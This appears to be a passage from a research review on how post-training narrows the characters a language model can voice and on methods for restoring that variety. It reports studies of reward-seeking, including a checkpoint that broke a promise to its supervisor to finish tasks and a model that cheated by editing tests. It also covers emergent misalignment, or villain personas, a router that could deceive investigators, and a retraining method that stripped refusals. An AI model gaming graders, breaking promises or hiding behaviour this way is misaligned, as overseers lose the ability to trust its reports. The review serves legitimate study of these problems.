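A model's knowledge of how villains talk also survives post-training. As described earlier, training an assistant that has finished post-training to write insecure code can make it malicious on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. The model may start to say that it wants to harm people or take over the world. None of this is in the insecure code, so the model must have learned to talk this way before it was trained on that code.

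However, a capable model might work out what a villain would say without already having a villain character, and the same objection applies to the retraining test proposed for the farmer.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the base version of GPT-4o, then looked for features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. The feature that controlled the resulting misalignment most strongly, which they call the toxic persona, could make the original model malicious or make the fine-tuned one less so. In pretraining text, it responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. The fine-tuned model was therefore using a feature that the base model already used to process such characters' speech.

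Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in models without safety training, so losing that training doesn't fully explain the effect. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that other features become less active in the misaligned models, and that reactivating some of them restores good behaviour. Suppressing many of these features in the original model did little to make it malicious. Weakening the Assistant may therefore not be enough to cause misalignment unless something else also makes the villain more likely.

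Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. But training on related text wasn't enough to cause emergent misalignment. The structure of the answers or model-written phrasing also mattered. A simple account of training as evidence about a speaker doesn't explain why.

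Together, these experiments are strong evidence that at least one kind of unwanted character, the villain, survives post-training. Villains are also among the most likely to survive, because fiction is full of them and the model needs only a stock one to sound malicious. The experiments therefore don't show that a character who appears in only a few hundred forum posts would survive too.

### What the methods are likely to miss

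Marks and colleagues warn that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to overestimate how many features are reused. Some methods make this bias almost certain. For example, Wang and colleagues built their dictionary of features from the base model's activations, so it was well suited to finding a villain character the base model already had but could easily have missed something that existed only after fine-tuning.

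*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) shows that standard methods can miss changes even when researchers know that training has altered a model. It tests several methods on ten models that had received narrow fine-tuning. A crosscoder with space reserved for differences between the original and fine-tuned models found a relevant feature in all ten. One existing method succeeded in only six, and crosscoders of the type that Minder and colleagues recommend also missed some.

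The same problem makes it hard to prove from activations that post-training has erased a character. If a search finds no feature for sceptical farmers, the model may represent them with a combination of features, or the dictionary may lack the right entry. Finding separate features for farming, distrust and dry humour wouldn't prove that the sceptical farmer had survived either. To write as him, the model also has to represent how those traits fit together, such as which promises he distrusts and when he would joke instead of arguing.

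Steering can show that a model's weights still support a particular behaviour, while matching activations show only that two models represent some texts in similar ways. To test whether the range of characters survives post-training, researchers would need to have the base model write in the voices of many different people, use those texts to find activation directions, and check whether steering the post-trained model along them produces writing that matches what such people say. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did the first part of this for four traits, but none of these studies compared the steered text with the words of real people.

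## Attempts to bring the lost variety back

Steering requires access to a model's activations, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have. Researchers have found several other ways to make a post-trained model's answers more varied, from rewording the prompt to retraining the model. More varied answers are direct evidence that some of the base model's range survived post-training only if the variety comes from the post-trained model's own weights. It may instead come from new training data or from the base model's weights, which some methods mix back in.

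### Raising the temperature

The simplest method is to raise the temperature, which leaves the weights unchanged. If the model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ the program draws that token with probability

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose a model is starting a letter about field edges. It assigns a probability of 99% to "While", which begins a courteous summary, and 0.99% to "Rubbish", which begins the sceptical farmer's reply. Another 50,000 tokens that make no sense there share the remaining 0.01%. At a temperature of 1.5, "Rubbish" rises to 4%, but the senseless tokens rise to a combined 7%. At a temperature of 2, "Rubbish" is at 3% and the senseless tokens total 67%. A program can discard improbable tokens before sampling, but a strict cut-off would also discard "Rubbish".

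This may be why text-davinci-002, in janus's tests, began producing nonsense before it gave anything other than its stock reply. Later models show a milder version of the problem. When Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.4 to 1.4 for poems by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, higher temperatures generally made the poems more varied but worse.

Zhang and colleagues' proposed formula for typicality bias raises the base probabilities of equally good answers to a power greater than 1. A sampling temperature equal to that power would reverse this exactly if it applied to whole answers, but programs apply temperature to one token at a time, which gives a different result.

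### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues instead propose changing the request. In their method, verbalized sampling, the user asks for five responses "with their corresponding probabilities". In the paper's illustration, a model asked five separate times for a joke about coffee gave the same one each time, about a coffee that got mugged. When asked once for five jokes with their probabilities, it gave five different ones.

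Zhang and colleagues argue that a narrowed model gives the most typical reply to whatever it is asked. That reply is a particular joke when a user asks for one joke, but a varied list when the user asks for five jokes with probabilities.

They tested this on poems, stories and jokes with models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The table gives average semantic diversity as a percentage.

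| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers at once | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| The same, after step-by-step reasoning | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

Verbalized sampling roughly doubled the variety of poems and jokes, and human raters also found its output the most varied. But going by the table, asking for five answers at once accounts alone for 59% to 89% of the gain from the basic method.

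*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise reports that verbalized sampling does about as well as a plain request for many answers, or slightly worse. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o found 93% of the correct answers within 100 attempts when it received the plain request and 87% when it also had to give probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model found 92% with the plain request and 94% with probabilities.

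Zhang and colleagues used the 70B version of Tulu 3, whose base model is available, to measure how much of the base model's variety returned. The base model's diversity score was 22.5%. After DPO, the score was 5.3% with ordinary requests and about 15% with verbalized sampling. They describe this as recovering 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Since ordinary requests already produced 24% of it, verbalized sampling regained a little over half of what post-training had removed.

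All of this variety came from the post-trained model's own weights, which is evidence against Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that changes at the time of use cannot fix the narrowing. The only such change they had tried was suppressing the chain of thought. However, a model writing a list can vary its answers by avoiding earlier ones, as the post-trained models did with random numbers, without drawing on the range of answers it learned in pretraining.

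Zhang and colleagues checked this by asking models to "Name a US state." They used a collection of about 900 million web documents to estimate how often each state would appear as an answer in pretraining text, then measured the KL divergence between those frequencies and the models' answers. For GPT-4.1 it was 0.54 with separate requests, 0.44 with a plain list and 0.14 with stated probabilities. Claude 4 Sonnet's results were similar. Asking for probabilities therefore helps here, because they reflect what is common in human text. But this is closer to stating the percentages in a survey than to answering as one of the people surveyed, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other.

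With verbalized sampling, models also still answer as the Assistant. On 353 harmful requests, they refused 98.2% of the time with ordinary prompts and 97.5% with verbalized sampling. When asked about starting a forest fire, one model gave several refusals, all in the same character, some curt and others with a warning about the law or an appeal to protect nature.

A test with simulated donors is more relevant to human characters. It used conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate part of a small payment to Save the Children. Each model played the person being persuaded, using a description of the real participant. Verbalized sampling produced a spread of donations closer to the real one than ordinary prompting did. Using this method, GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small Llama model fine-tuned on the real participants' replies. In one conversation, the simulated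 donor offered ten cents, then decided to keep the full two dollars because money for groceries was tight that week.

The donation result is better evidence of recovered human behaviour than varied jokes are, though the simulated donors still wrote in more complex language than people did. The overall spread of donations could also match the human one even if the model made generous people refuse and reluctant people give.

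Most methods for restoring variety are scored only on how much the answers differ. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) also measures coverage of cultural knowledge and values, and reports that sampling answers while the model reasons in different languages broadens it. But coverage is still a measure of range, and a model could cover many values without matching any particular person's.

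### Removing the chat format

Chatbot software wraps each user message in a chat template, a fixed layout with markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Nearly all post-training uses such a layout, so the layout itself may prompt the model to act as the Assistant. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving five small post-trained models the same instructions with and without the template.

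Answers were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons across models and tasks. For example, one model generated 1,024 news headlines in each format. With the template, nearly all were about science, while the plain instruction also produced headlines about sport, health and politics. Raising the temperature added less variety with the template than without it. Telling a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to be creative, while keeping the template, raised the diversity of its stories only from 0.33 to 0.34. Its stories scored 0.48 with the plain instruction.

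The layout mattered more than the exact markers. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones restored only a little variety. Replacing them with the plain words "user" and "assistant" restored more, but the output was still much less varied than with the bare instruction. This fits the persona selection model, since any text laid out as a conversation with an assistant suggests that an assistant is about to speak.

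To study the trade-off, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model once with a template and once without. The table shows how diverse each version's stories were on two collections of story prompts, and its scores on school mathematics and on following formatting instructions.

| Model and format | WritingPrompts | ROCStories | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
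| Base model | – | – | 26% | 18% |
| Trained and prompted with the template | 0.42 | 0.36 | 39% | 31% |
| Trained with it, prompted without it | 0.55 | 0.47 | 24% | 16% |
| Trained and prompted without it | 0.53 | 0.40 | 44% | 31% |

Without its template, the fine-tuned model performed about as badly as the base model on both tests of ability, as if much of the fine-tuning had been switched off. Some of the added variety in its stories may therefore come from not following the prompt.

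The last row is a useful check because that model was never trained on a template and followed instructions well. Yun and colleagues consider its answers about as varied as those in the row above. That is roughly true on WritingPrompts, where it kept 80% of the extra variety, but on ROCStories it kept only about 30%. A plain instruction seems to bring back variety partly because it differs from the training format. If developers trained on plain instructions, those might bring out the Assistant too.

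Marks and colleagues report that larger models also behave much like base models outside the chat format. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the bare text "Please write me a poem about cats", it treated the sentence as part of a programming notebook and continued with the technical details that end such a file. A post-trained model can therefore still predict ordinary documents, at least when nothing in the text suggests an assistant. But a notebook file doesn't portray a person, so the example is little evidence of whether human characters survive unchanged.

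Another of their experiments suggests that the Assistant's preferences can spread to other speakers. The model is given a message in which a user offers the Assistant one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads means working out the odds of a dice roll, and tails means writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. The message stops just after the user writes that the coin has come up, so the model has to give the result in the user's words. Nothing in the text makes either result more likely.

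Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Marks and colleagues repeated the test in 50 versions, varying the tasks and whether heads or tails led to the preferred one. The post-trained model consistently favoured the result that would give the Assistant its preferred task. The base model usually assigned each result a probability near 50%.

One proposed explanation is "persona leakage", in which post-training strengthens the Assistant's traits in every character the model writes. Another is that the model has learned to expect stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer. In that case, the user in this test could still sound perfectly human, and only the coin would be biased.

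The experiment kept a conversation's layout, so it doesn't contradict the cat example. But Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document on making a biological weapon, with no conversation, and the model changed the subject every time. Removing the chat format can therefore bring back much of the base model's behaviour without removing the Assistant's influence. A sceptical farmer written outside the chat format might keep his grammar and grievances but become a little too reasonable for the character.

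### Borrowing from the base model

If the base model's weights are available, a developer can have the base and post-trained models write answers together. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, first compared the variety and quality of each model's answers. Out of ten answers per prompt, the base version of Llama 3 8B gave an average of 8.1 with distinct meanings, and the post-trained version gave 2.6. A reward model scored the quality of the base model's answers at 1.3 on average and the post-trained model's at 7.6.

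Their method chooses between the models at each word. In one version, the base model writes the next word whenever its own most probable token falls below a threshold:

$$\max_{y} P_{\text{base}}(y \mid \text{text so far}) < \gamma.$$

A low maximum means many words could reasonably follow, so this is a good place for variety. When the maximum is high, the post-trained model chooses the word. The better versions also use a rule based on content, such as having the post-trained model handle punctuation or words like "and" and "if". In the farmer's letter, the base model might choose the first word of his complaint, while the post-trained model keeps the sentence coherent.

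Wang and colleagues tested the method on matched pairs from Llama 3 and Olmo 2, using open-ended instructions, dialogue and creative writing. They compared how well methods traded off diversity against quality, with many measures of each. Their best version was a 21.3% overall improvement on the strongest rival that needed no retraining, and human judges also favoured it. Raising $\gamma$ makes the base model generate more of the words, so a user can choose how much quality to give up for variety. According to *PRISM* (2026), which proposes another sampling method (unrelated to the prompts of that name in the Olmo 3 study), few existing methods offer this kind of control.

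The extra variety here comes from the base model, so the results can't show that the post-trained model kept any of it. They suggest that a post-trained model can continue sensibly from words it would rarely have produced itself.

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which passes its output to the next. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) replaced one continuous block of layers in the post-trained model with the corresponding layers from the base model, without any further training.

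They tested every possible block on requests for random numbers and letters, such as a whole number from 0 to 5. Quality was the total probability of valid answers, and diversity was how evenly that probability was spread among them. They chose the block that gave the most diversity while keeping at least 90% of the post-trained model's quality. This restored 6 of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B, 16 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 11 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B.

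Random numbers are a poor stand-in for human variety, but the chosen blocks worked well on other tasks. On poems, stories and jokes, diversity rose by an average of 42.5% and quality fell by 2.1%. On open questions such as "Name a national park in the United States", the share of correct answers that the models found at least once rose by 169.5%, while the share of their answers that were correct fell by 1.8%. Averaging all the weights of the two models raised diversity in creative writing by only 27.3% and lowered quality by 6.0%. Restoring the same number of layers at the start of the network did little, and restoring them at the end sometimes made answers much less accurate.

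The restored layers come from the base model, so this isn't direct evidence that the variety survived post-training either. But in Llama, replacing just six of the 32 layers with base layers made the answers much more varied. The other 26 layers were unchanged from the post-trained model, so they must still have been able to turn that variety into coherent text. This suggests that post-training had not damaged the whole network's ability to vary its answers. The case is weaker for Qwen, because more than half of its layers came from the base model.

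Zhang, Wang and Soh did not test whether the restored models could play assigned characters. Their scoring guide for poems and stories included "nuanced characters" only as one of several aspects of good writing. A natural next test would be to give a restored model the Pew questions and see whether its simulated Republicans and Democrats answer more like real ones.

### Retraining on ordinary text

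Some post-trained models have no public base model. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-20b, a model trained to reason before it answers. According to VentureBeat (2025), the researcher Jack Morris made a version that behaves much more like a base model. He added new weights, equal to about 0.3% of the model's parameters, and trained them on ordinary web text. The new version continued text instead of reasoning about it, and its output was freer and more varied. It also stopped refusing many requests that the original refused, so the method creates safety risks.

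Morris argued that if most of what a model learned in pretraining is still in its weights, a small change should be enough to bring it out. The result fits that argument. An untrained model could not learn to write fluently about every subject from so little text, so most of the new version's knowledge must have come from the original weights. The new version also reproduced passages from three of the six books Morris tried. Nobody could work out a book's exact wording from unrelated web pages, so the model had probably stored those passages before he retrained it.

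It is harder to tell how much of the variety was recovered and how much was relearned. Web text has many authors, and training on it teaches a model to write like them whether or not it could before. The 0.3% amounts to about 60 million numbers, enough to store a good deal of new material.

Morris claims only to have recovered the base model's distribution "with some error", not its original weights. Outsiders can't measure that error without the original base model. The new version also sometimes became a polite chatbot again when the prompt looked like a conversation, so some of the Assistant remained.

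Retraining can restore variety even when it isn't meant to. In Olmo 3's Instruct line, the second round of SFT brought back a median of 40% of the lost diversity across tasks. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to the broader data, but note that retraining a collapsed model may itself have effects. The added variety could be what the model had lost, something new, or a mixture of both, as with the recognition training that restored steerability in one-sided models.

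A short round of training may teach a model something new rather than only bring out what it already knows. Marks and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. Guo and colleagues found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining text, which suggests that later training adds little. But Donoway and colleagues found that small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch. Teaching a model a common voice, such as an angry forum user's, might be as easy as recovering it.

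### A fair test of erasure

Researchers could separate recovery from relearning by comparing two models that differ only in whether their pretraining text included the character's writing. They would pretrain model $A$ on a large collection of text that includes half of a particular farmer's letters, and model $B$ on the same collection without those letters. They would then give both models identical post-training, which contains nothing by him, to produce $A'$ and $B'$.

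Next, they would train all four models briefly on a few of his letters about milk prices and tractor repairs. After every few steps, they would measure how well each model predicts his letters about field edges, which only $A$ saw in pretraining. If $\ell_M(k)$ is model $M$'s average prediction error on those letters after $k$ steps, the share of the original advantage that survives post-training is

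$$R(k) = \frac{\ell_{B'}(k) - \ell_{A'}(k)}{\ell_B(k) - \ell_A(k)}.$$

$R$ is the advantage that remains after post-training divided by the advantage a base model gets from earlier exposure to the farmer. If the base models differ by 0.40 after 50 steps and the post-trained models differ by 0.30, then $R$ is 0.75, so three quarters of the advantage remains.

If post-training only suppressed the farmer, $R$ might start near zero and rise quickly as the retraining lifted the suppression. If post-training erased him, $R$ would stay near zero while the base models still showed a clear difference. Both post-trained models would have to overcome the same suppression, so suppression could not be mistaken for erasure.

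The letters would need to contain opinions that $B'$ couldn't infer from his age, job and politics, such as a dislike of one particular kind of hedge. Prediction error depends heavily on spelling and phrasing, so researchers should also ask the models new questions and compare their answers with his views.

One farmer is too few to generalize from, but two pretraining runs could test many people. Researchers could add fifty little-known writers to $A$'s text and a different fifty to $B$'s, so that each model serves as the comparison for the other's writers. Some writers could appear in thousands of documents and others in only a few, which would show whether rare characters disappear first. Pretraining two frontier models would be very expensive, but *Echo Chamber* shows that researchers can control the pretraining text of models with up to a billion parameters. Models that small may portray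 people too crudely for the results to apply to larger ones.

None of the studies described here ran this test on human characters. The closest are the relearning experiments with artificial rules and invented biographies. Both used material the models could not have guessed, and a made-up birthday meets that condition much more easily than a person's outlook does.

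## Keeping human characters as an anchor under further training

Developers keep training a model after it has become an assistant, increasingly with reinforcement learning. A human-grounded anchor is whatever keeps the model's character tied, during that training, to the human characters it learned from text. The anchor could be the Assistant itself, a wide repertoire of other characters, or a saved copy of the base model, and losing characters would threaten each one differently.

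### Three possible anchors

If developers build the Assistant from human traits such as patience and honesty, people can predict much of what it will do in a new situation, because they know how patient and honest people behave. The model could lose the ability to play other characters, such as a sceptical farmer or a retired civil servant, and still have a recognisably human Assistant. The danger is that further training changes the Assistant's own traits.

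A toy experiment shows how far those traits can move when the training signal comes only from the model itself. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had a small post-trained Qwen model rate its own answers from 0 to 9 and used the ratings as the reward. All 60 runs started from the same weights and used the same questions in the same order, but one produced a Party loyalist, another a character in love with the universe, and another strings of hyphenated words. The resulting models were largely consistent from one question to the next, so consistency alone doesn't show that training has preserved the character the developers chose.

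If a model can play a wide range of human characters, a later round of training meant to produce a strict tutor or a cautious engineer can draw on a character the model already has instead of building an unfamiliar one. Default collapse leaves these characters intact, steerability loss makes them hard to reach, and erasure destroys them. But even a full range of characters doesn't determine what the model tries to achieve. It could write convincingly as many different people while its decisions as an agent depended only on what scores well.

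The saved copy of the base model doesn't change, because nobody trains it further, but its influence on the model in training can weaken. If developers use the SFT model as the reference instead of the base model, a KL penalty can at best protect the variety of characters that remained after SFT.

### Whether the Assistant explains everything the model does

An Assistant with human traits is a good anchor only if those traits control the model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this. At one extreme, the network is a "masked shoggoth", an alien monster with goals of its own, which may resemble no person's, and it plays the Assistant only while that serves those goals. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and any goals belong to the simulated characters. Someone who fully understood the Assistant would then rarely be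 surprised by what the model did.

In the router view, which lies between them, post-training adds a simple mechanism that selects which character speaks. If developers reward a chatbot for keeping users in conversation, the network might learn to switch characters until it finds one that the user enjoys. The system as a whole would then pursue longer conversations, even if none of the characters wanted them.

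Marks and colleagues also describe a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to make Alice lie or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switched, Bob would be telling the truth, so an investigator who tested each character's honesty would find nothing wrong. This is a problem for anyone who treats a wide repertoire as a safeguard, because a router with more characters to choose from has more ways to produce the behavior it was trained to produce.

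Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without human characters. For example, networks that started from random weights have learned to play chess at a superhuman level without any human games. Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect language models to be different. First, post-training may mostly bring out abilities that the base model already has. Second, simulating a character is an easy way to produce the behaviour that post-training rewards. Pretraining has already taught the network to simulate agents with all sorts of goals and beliefs, and most post-training rewards conversation that a knowledgeable, decent person could have written. Training tends to adapt what is already there, much as evolution reshaped the same forelimb bones in different vertebrates.

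Both reasons could weaken as post-training grows. More training gives a network more chances to learn things it didn't learn in pretraining. Characters also become less useful for tasks unlike anything a person does, such as reading raw genomic data or running machinery in hundreds of factories at once. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, a forum post, argues that weak RL may look like selecting a character, but that strong RL favours whatever behaviour earns reward, whether or not any human-like character would do it. Marks and colleagues say that their account did not seem to get worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when post-training expanded considerably. This is an informed impression rather than a measurement, from people who work on one company's models.

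### When a model follows its grader

During RL, an automated grader scores a model's answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that does what they intend will behave identically to one that does whatever the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told these models apart by training two copies of a model on invented memos, articles and transcripts. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. The second copy's documents swap those preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks.

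Many of the preferences were trivial, such as double rather than single quotation marks in code, so that the model had no other reason to choose one. Write $R_1$ for the share of programs with double quotation marks when the grader supposedly prefers them, and $R_2$ for the share when the other authority does. The measure of reward-seeking is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

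If $R_1$ is 80% and $R_2$ is 30%, $\Delta$ is about 2.2, and the positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones, whether the other authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, how strongly the model sided with one over the other changed much less during training. So the model had become more sensitive to the grader in particular, rather than to authorities in general.

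The researchers then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool, but breaking the promise would let it complete its task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after reading documents saying that the grader rewards finished tasks and leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants finished tasks. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint had already broken its promise nearly 87% of the time before it read any documents, so its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewards honesty.

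This is good evidence that a model's apparent values can come to depend on what it expects will earn reward. It is less clear how common this change is. The rise comes from a single RL run, most of the tasks were short, and released models also receive safety training. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3 and did not find it. That suggests RL with verifiable rewards doesn't always have this effect. However, Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to make their documents work reliably, and they warn that a negative result in a new model could come from the set-up.

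Reward-seeking also doesn't prove that a model has moved away from human characters. Some pupils write whatever the examiner wants to read, and some employees break promises to meet targets. The late checkpoint may have become more like such people. Some evidence fits this reading. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained by RL on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one coding-style choice, the preference gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, even though style had nothing to do with the cheating. A narrow bad habit had spread to unrelated choices, as also happens when training on insecure code brings out a villainous character.

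The two readings imply different behaviour when there is no grader. A human-like careerist would still have some tastes, loyalties and scruples, whereas a model that only pursued the grader's approval would have nothing in particular to guide it. Højmark and colleagues did not test for this difference. They also did not check whether the late checkpoint could still write in other people's voices, so o3 may or may not have kept a wide repertoire while its aims moved towards reward.

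### How reinforcement learning spreads a trait

The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty shows how a trait can spread even if nobody rewards it. Let $p$ be the share of answers that have the trait, and let $g$ be how much more reward those answers earn on average than the others. As the reward pressure $\beta$ increases, the share changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{d\beta} = \mathrm{Cov}(\text{trait}, \text{reward}) = p(1-p)\,g.$$

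Biologists use the same relation, the Price equation, to describe how a trait spreads in a population when it correlates with having more offspring. If the base model's blunt writers happen to get more proofs right, bluntness will spread even if tone doesn't affect the grade.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this in a small simulation where reward depended only on an action's quality. Training still made a separate trait more frequent when it was more common among good actions, and less frequent when it was less common among them. These changes closely matched the equation. If no available action displayed the trait, its frequency could not change.

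Actual training may act even more slowly on rare traits than the formula suggests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a related equation to forecast what RL will do to a model after SFT. If $L$ is the logarithm of the odds that an answer shows some behaviour, then

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, p(1-p),$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that depends on the training recipe. With the same advantage $g$, the log-odds of a behaviour found in one answer in 100 move about 25 times more slowly than those of a behaviour found in half. A rare voice would thus be hard for RL to promote and also slow to disappear. With the constant fitted on one run, a version of the equation for reward predicted the gains in 318 runs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains. But it forecasts how often a behaviour appears on the training tasks, and leaves out any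 damage that the same changes in the weights do elsewhere.

RL can still make rare options less likely. In a game from *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a key usually works but a hammer is sometimes the better choice. When models tried the better option often enough, RL taught them to switch to it when it worked better. When they almost never switched, RL kept rewarding the key and cut the small probability the base model had given the hammer by a quarter to a half. The same could happen to the sceptical farmer in a task he would sometimes do better than the Assistant, if the Assistant's approach usually succeeds and the model almost never tries the farmer's.

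Reward-seeking, by contrast, could benefit from more varied RL. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, variety makes reward-seeking more likely to take over, even from a lower starting probability. The intuition is that a habit such as checking for off-by-one errors helps with some programs, while working out what the grader rewards helps with almost every task. But a conscientious Assistant would also do well on almost every task, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over conscientiousness. Reward-seeking has the advantage on tasks where the grader rewards something the developers didn't want. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Developers could use such measurements to correct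 the responsible tasks instead of only penalising the trait after it appears.

### Staying close to the starting model

A KL penalty is the most direct way to use a saved model as an anchor, but some developers have stopped using it in RL with verifiable rewards for practical reasons, as in the reasoning version of Olmo 3. The penalty helps stop a model from exploiting mistakes in a learned reward model, but it is less needed when a program checks the answers, because the program is usually harder to exploit. The penalty also discourages the large change from the starting model that learning to reason at length requires, and computing it means running a second model throughout training.

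RL may stay fairly close to its starting point without a penalty, because the model learns from its own answers. Suppose it solves a share $s$ of problems of some kind. Of all the models that would always answer correctly, the closest one keeps the original correct answers in their original proportions and drops the rest. Its KL divergence from the starting model is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log\frac{1}{s}.$$

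For a success rate of 50%, that is only 0.69. Example answers written by another model can be much further away, since the starting model might almost never write anything like them. This helps explain why RL applied directly to Olmo 3's base model removed so little variety while SFT removed so much. But training doesn't have to end at the closest solution. In *Echo Chamber*, for example, it moved to a single format.

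Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that the change RL makes to the weights is simpler than its size suggests. Keeping only the strongest direction of change preserved over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. This is encouraging for adding reasoning without disturbing the rest of the model, though they didn't measure the effect on characters, and even a change in a single direction can have broad effects, as steering shows.

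A small distance from the starting model doesn't guarantee that its character has stayed the same either. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how a judge model's trait can pass to the model being trained through the scores alone. In one setting, averaging the score over each answer's tokens instead of summing it cut the KL divergence by about 85%, from 0.91 to 0.14, but cut the measured transfer of the trait by only about 63%, from 0.089 to 0.033. The effect is small and appeared in only six of eight pairs of runs, but it shows why a developer shouldn't treat a low KL divergence as proof that the model's character is intact.

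The penalty also doesn't distinguish between kinds of change. Imagine that each answer began with a label $z$ naming its speaker, followed by the text $y$. The total divergence would then split exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(z)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(z)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid z)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid z)\big)\Big].$$

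The first part measures changes in who speaks, and the second measures changes in how each speaker writes. An ordinary penalty weights them equally, so teaching the farmer to answer the question he was asked could incur as large a penalty as removing him. A developer who wants useful answers from a wide range of people needs to restrict the first kind of change and leave the second fairly free.

### Annotation-anchored training

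*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method based on nearly the same idea, except that its labels describe what a text is about instead of who is speaking. During pretraining, a short annotation precedes each document. For a passage from an old novel, it might list the topic as family relationships, the field as literature and the action as a departure, followed by the characters' names. In post-training, the model sees a prompt, an annotation and an answer, but the loss covers only the answer. The model therefore learns to answer a prompt given an annotation, but isn't directly trained to choose the annotation.

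When someone uses the finished model, it writes an annotation first and then an answer that fits it. The method aims for the distribution

$$P(y \mid x) = \int R(z \mid x)\, Q^{*}(y \mid x, z)\, dz,$$

where $R$ is the spread of annotations $z$ learned in pretraining, and $Q^{*}$ is the way of answering learned in post-training.

Before testing the method, Springer and colleagues measured how the variety of a model's stories depends on its size. They compared matched base and post-trained models from the Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the Llama 3 family, from 1 to 70 billion. The models wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and another model labelled each story by location, genre, main character's name and five other attributes. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger post-trained models generally wrote less varied ones. Asking for several stories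 at once increased variety but did not close the gap between base and post-trained models.

A likely explanation is that larger models fit the narrow post-training data more closely. Consistent with this, models that predicted the post-training data better wrote less varied stories, and adding examples of the same kind reduced variety further. If the trend continues to frontier scale, the largest models will have the most characters to lose and the strongest tendency to stop using them. But the stories only show default collapse, because the prompts didn't ask for particular characters.

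With annotations, both relationships reversed, so adding post-training examples and fitting the post-training data more closely each made answers more varied. On stories, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained with annotations closed about 85% of the gap in variety between ordinary SFT and the base model. Models trained with annotations were also more varied than standard ones on three other benchmarks.

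This is the most promising method here for keeping a model's default outputs varied, but it has limits. Even if developers leave annotations out of the loss, a long RL run might still change which ones the model generates, because the same weights produce both the annotations and the answers. Developers must also add annotations during pretraining, which is expensive and doesn't help existing models. And a model could choose varied topics but write about all of them in the Assistant's voice. To protect human characters, the annotations would have to describe speakers, such as "retired dairy farmer, distrusts government schemes", and researchers would have to compare the answers with those of actual farmers.

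Mixing ordinary pretraining text into later training is simpler. If $\lambda$ sets the weight of that text, the model minimises

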